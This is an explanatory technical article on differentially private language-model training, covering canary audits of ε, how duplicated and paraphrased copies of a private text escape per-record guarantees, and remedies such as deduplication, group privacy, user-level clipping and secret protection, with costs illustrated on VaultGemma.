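| Audit of a fine-tuned GPT-2 at ε = 4 | Lower limit on ε, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard design, each canary used about 100 times in training | 0.84 |
| Ordinary text before the secret token, in place of random tokens | 0.63 |
| Each canary used about 10 times, with a lower sampling rate | 0.43 |
| Each canary used about once | 0 |
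| Training and scoring on the whole text, not just the secret token | 0 |

The last row shows the same problem as the memorized sentence, because the loss on the rest of the text masks the loss on one token. The row above it suggests that the same audit would find little in a model like VaultGemma, which was trained on each sequence about four times on average.

A lower limit of 1 is consistent with a true ε of 1, 4 or anything in between. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99, so this audit could never have confirmed that ε was 4. Such an audit is mainly useful for catching mistakes. If a developer promises ε = 0.5 and an audit finds that ε is at least 1, the accounting or the code is wrong. A low result is much less informative. One example is the AUC of 0.54 that Tran and colleagues' reference attack reached after they fine-tuned GPT-2 with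 DP-SGD, down from 0.97.

Panda and colleagues' canaries were distinct records whose secret tokens appeared nowhere else. For such texts, record membership and text presence are the same, so the result provides little evidence about a letter on four sites. In particular, a lower limit of 1 for one copy does not imply a lower limit of 4 for four copies, because group privacy multiplies only upper limits. For example, a procedure that published only whether the number of copies was odd or even, with some noise, would reveal a single copy but not a pair.

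To measure the effect of repetition, an auditor has to plant each canary several times and account for the number of copies when interpreting the result. Suppose a developer promises ε = 2 per record, and an audit with four copies of each canary gives a lower bound of 2.8. This is consistent with the promise, because group privacy allows up to 8 for four copies. The result implies only that ε for one record is at least 0.7, ignoring δ. But for someone whose letter occurs four times, a privacy loss of at least 2.8 is possible, which is more than the promised 2.

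## Ways to obtain a guarantee that covers repeated text

The patient's letter appears in several records, but the published ε covers only one. A developer can delete the extra copies before training, lower the per-record ε enough that the combined ε for several records is still small, or redefine a record so that it contains all the copies. These remedies protect against different kinds of repetition, and most make the model worse.

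### Deleting copies before training

Deduplication is the easiest remedy. If each page fills one record and the developer keeps a single copy of every distinct page, the patient's four identical pages become one. After deduplication, a collection that had all four pages differs by only one record from a collection that had none, so at ε = 2 the cap on a test for those copies falls from 0.98 to 0.76. If the collection includes another site's copy of the forum owner's page, removing the forum's page doesn't change the deduplicated data, so no test can detect the removal. Deduplication doesn't remove the blogger's paraphrase, which is worded differently, so the patient still has two records and a cap of 0.86.

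In practice, the four sites probably surround the letter with their own menus and adverts, so the pages differ. A developer who wants to remove these copies has to delete near-matches as well. Whether the program keeps a document then depends on which other documents are in the collection, and this can damage the privacy guarantee.

Take the 200-token letter and a program that treats two documents as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8. Eight blogs post the letter with three scattered words changed, and each blog changes different words. Every version shares 181 of its 196 5-grams with the original, which gives a similarity of 0.86. Any two versions share only 166, which gives 0.73. So each version is a duplicate of the original, but no version is a duplicate of another:

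| Pages collected | Pages kept |
|---|---|
| The eight edited versions | All eight |
| The eight edited versions and the forum's original | The original only |

Adding the forum's page adds one record and removes eight other versions, so the two datasets that reach DP-SGD differ in nine records. At ε = 2 per record, the guarantee for the forum's page is only ε = 18. An adversary can check whether the eight versions are missing instead of looking for the page itself.

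Deduplication also helps the patient. She is comparing the case where none of the nine pages are in the data with the case where all nine are, and after deduplication these cases differ by only one record. But if the company never collected the forum's page, all eight versions stay in the data and she gains nothing.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that this effect can invalidate a stated guarantee. They built an image dataset in which one picture determined whether deduplication kept 256 others, trained classifiers on the result with DP-SGD, and measured how much the classifiers leaked about that picture. Where the accounting gave ε = 1, 1.5 and 3, the true values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The accounting was correct for the deduplicated dataset, but its guarantee did not extend to the people in the original collection.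 Someone has to arrange this worst case, though anyone who can publish web pages can add documents to a web corpus. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to deduplicate, because they consider the risk from keeping duplicates far greater. Kandpal and colleagues also consider deduplication necessary under private training.

### Accounting for deduplication

*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) offers a partial solution by bounding the extra privacy loss from steps such as deduplication. When neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, the paper's version of deduplication can change no more records than the largest cluster of near-copies contains. The developer can then add the privacy loss from that many changes to the published ε.

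The bound is useful only if the largest cluster is small. Hu and colleagues expect this in practice, noting that near-duplicates typically make up less than 10% of text datasets. But a dataset with few near-duplicates can still have a large cluster. Near-duplicates make up well under 10% of C4, yet its largest cluster has more than 250,000 documents.

The limit on cluster size also has to hold for every dataset the guarantee covers, not just the one the developer has. Hu and colleagues describe a dataset much like the eight blogs, in which adding one record makes deduplication remove all the others. They propose testing privately whether the data are close to such a case, and refusing to train if they are. They work this out in detail for a different preprocessing step, and their list of bounds has no entry for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with random batches, the method used for VaultGemma.

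A filter that judges each document by itself avoids the problem, because removing one document never affects whether another is kept. Examples include dropping every page that contains a phone number and dropping every page that matches a fixed public list.

### A smaller ε for a chosen number of copies

A developer can also leave the copies in and set a stricter guarantee for each record. Under generic group privacy, limiting the privacy loss from a text's presence to ε = 2 when it appears in up to ten records requires ε = 0.2 per record. A test for one record then has an advantage of at most 0.10, and a test for ten copies has an advantage of at most 0.63. The developer also needs a smaller δ per record, because the δ for ten records is about 29 times the δ for one.

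This method doesn't require finding the copies, because group privacy covers any ten records, whatever their wording. If the developer underestimates the number of copies, protection weakens gradually. A letter that appears in eleven records has ε = 2.2, and a letter that appears in fifty has ε = 10.

The generic conversion adds more noise than necessary. Ganesh's method uses the structure of DP-SGD to calculate the noise needed to cover ten copies directly. Chua and colleagues used the generic conversion in an early version of their paper on user-level privacy and later replaced it with the tighter accounting.

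Either way, training needs more noise. In the rough estimate for VaultGemma, one record has a strength of μ = 0.047, and ten copies have ten times that. Bringing ten copies back down to 0.047 would take a σ of about 2.8 instead of 0.61, or 4.6 times as much noise. Google could compensate with batches 4.6 times as large, about 2.4 million sequences each, because each training step divides the noisy sum by the batch size. But if the corpus stayed the same size, each record would enter batches 4.6 times as often and leak more. To avoid that, the corpus would have to grow from 13 trillion tokens to about 60 trillion, and it would then probably contain more copies of the letter.

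### What scaling experiments imply

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found that the noise relative to batch size falls reliably only when a developer increases two of the three budgets (privacy, data and computing power) together, because increasing one alone soon stops helping. For example, with text from 100 million people and ε = 1, computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought little improvement, and the best model at that point had 114 million parameters.

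Private training also works best with much smaller models. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10. Covering ten copies with generic group privacy requires ε = 0.2 per record, one-fiftieth of that value.

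In these calculations, the amount of data is the number of individuals, even if each person contributes many sequences. Repeating one person's text therefore does not increase the amount of data, and a developer who wants to protect whole people has fewer units to train on than the token count suggests.

### Clipping a whole document or user

If all the copies belong to one unit, the developer can limit their influence together, as McMahan and colleagues did for each user's text. Chua and colleagues compare two ways to do it in fine-tuning:

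- Choose at most k records from each user, then run ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide k records.
- Draw users instead of records at each step, and clip the average gradient of each user's sampled records.

The second method puts the same limit on how far each user can shift the sum, whether the user has a phrase in 400 records or in one. It also doesn't require dividing the text into fixed records, because the developer can cut random chunks from a long text during training. The same procedure works for documents if the developer samples documents instead of users.

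The cost is clear in the Enron emails, which have 240,000 training records but only about 18,000 senders. With the first method, GPT-2 reached these perplexities on emails it had not trained on (lower is better):

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| ε = 3 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| ε = 8 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| No privacy | 23.0 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

A larger k gives the model more text to learn from but requires more noise. Of the three values tested, k = 5 was best at ε = 1 and k = 10 was best at ε = 8. Even then, the private model was much worse than the one trained without privacy.

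These methods limit how well a test can tell whether any text from one user, or any part of one document, was in the data. They cover paraphrases if the same user wrote them, but not copies that other people posted, such as those of the patient's letter.

Chua and colleagues also tried a unit based on subject. Their second dataset consists of book summaries without the authors' names, so they treated all the records about one book, 52 on average, as one unit. A unit like this could cover a whole family of texts, but here the dataset listed which book each record was about, and web pages have no such label linking them to the patient's letter.

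### Examples that belong to several people

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, attribute each example to everyone it concerns, such as the sender and all recipients of an email, and treat these people as its owners. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same number of examples, with the same owners, and differ only in the contents of examples that have one particular person among their owners, any or all of which may change.

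Clipping per user no longer works, since one email can belong to several users. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues instead select examples so that nobody owns more than k of them, then run DP-SGD with noise for k records. Their basic algorithm starts with the examples that have the fewest owners and keeps each one unless an owner has already reached the limit. With k = 2 and five emails, it works like this:

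| Email between | Decision |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Keep |
| Bob and Dana | Keep |
| Carol and Bob | Drop, because Bob already has two |
| Dana and Carol | Keep |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | Drop, because Bob already has two |

The algorithm selects emails using only their owners' names. Under this definition, neighbouring datasets have the same owners, so changing one person's text cannot affect which emails the algorithm keeps, as it can with deduplication. However, the guarantee does not hide who wrote to whom. A stronger definition would also hide whether a person appears at all, but the known algorithms for it are too slow to train even modest models.

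The limit can exclude most of the data. On 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, each attributed to its authors, the algorithm kept 22% of the abstracts at k = 2 and 28% at k = 3. This was close to optimal, as an exact solver kept only about 1.3% more. The algorithm is also more likely to keep papers with few authors, which in this dataset were less useful for training. Compared with a random subset of the same size, that bias raised the loss about as much as dividing ε by 1.4 or more.

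The algorithm can go through the list again and add second copies of examples whose owners are still under their limits. At k = 2, this raised the number of examples from 370,000 to 443,000 and lowered the loss. The repeats do not weaken the guarantee, because each one counts towards its owners' limits.

If the company could attribute all five of the patient's pages to her, a limit of k = 1 would let at most one of them into the training data, and the blogger's paraphrase would count toward that limit like any other page. But the method assumes that the developer already knows who owns each document, as an email provider does. A developer who scrapes the web would have to search for names, which would miss pages that describe the patient without naming her and mix up people who share a name.

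### Protecting a listed secret

Another approach is to stop an adversary from working out a secret, even if they can tell that the text containing it was in the training data. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) defines this protection with two probabilities for each secret, p and r. If the adversary gives no possible value of the secret a probability above p before seeing the model, their chance of guessing it correctly after seeing the model must be at most r.

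A long random secret is much easier to protect than the fact that a text was in the training data. Suppose the letter also contains the patient's phone number, with ten digits that the adversary cannot predict, so p is one in ten billion. If the letter takes up seven records in VaultGemma's training data, the group guarantee of ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ places no useful limit on a test for whether the letter was there. But it limits the chance of guessing the number to at most e¹⁴ · p + δ, or about one in 7,000. It doesn't protect her diagnosis in this way if the diagnosis can only be positive or negative, because the adversary starts with a 50% chance of guessing it and the limit after training is 100%.

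The definition allows a different p and r for each secret, and the training method uses this by giving each example a sampling weight. Examples with very frequent secrets enter batches less often, and the method then chooses the smallest noise that meets every target. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues tested it on scientific abstracts, using as stand-ins for secrets 100,000 fairly rare words that each appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. Compared with weighting every abstract equally, the method reduced the noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%.

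The trainer must know a great deal in advance:

- which secrets the data contain
- which examples contain each one
- what counts as changing only the secret in an example
- suitable values of p and r

They call the first three perhaps the hardest part of using the definition, and they don't say how to find the secrets. Their example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own code and wants to hide some algorithms from most employees. That company knows where to look and has a reason to keep the files in its training data. A company that scrapes the web doesn't know about the patient's letter, and if it did, it could delete the five pages.

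### Coverage of each remedy

| Remedy | Exact copies | Near-copies | Paraphrases | Copies nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete exact copies | One record left | Not covered | Not covered | Finds exact copies only |
| Delete near-copies | One record left | Removes those above the cutoff, with a side effect on other records | Mostly not covered | Finds those above the cutoff |
| Set ε for k records | Up to k records in total | Same | Same | Covered within the same total |
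| One unit per document | Only within one document | Same | Same | Not covered in other documents |
| One unit per user | Only in that user's text | Same | Same | Not covered in other users' text |
| Several owners per example | Covered if attributed to the person | Same | Same | Not covered |
| Protect listed secrets | Covered if listed | Same | Same | Not covered |

Combining the first and third remedies is probably the most practical choice for web text. Deleting exact copies leaves the patient with two records, so ε = 1 per record would give her ε = 2 overall. The developer would still have to guess how many edited versions and paraphrases a typical private text has.

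### The present price of private pretraining

Even a guarantee for single sequences is expensive. The technical report *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart, and with a GPT-2 model from 2019. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
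| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest in general knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, where they had the models write Wikipedia-style articles and checked each claim. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although the articles date from after GPT-2's training.

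A stricter guarantee would probably widen this gap, because models also learn ordinary facts from repetition. DP-SGD treats ten copies of a private letter the same way as ten pages that name a country's capital, so extra noise to hide the letter also hides the capital. To measure how much repetition a private model needs, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

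That experiment had only five facts at each frequency and used far less data than pretraining does. VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences make the noise much smaller relative to what the model learns, and the model can complete some passages that are common on the web. Nobody has published how many repetitions a model of that size needs to learn a fact at ε = 2, or how many more it would need at ε = 0.2.
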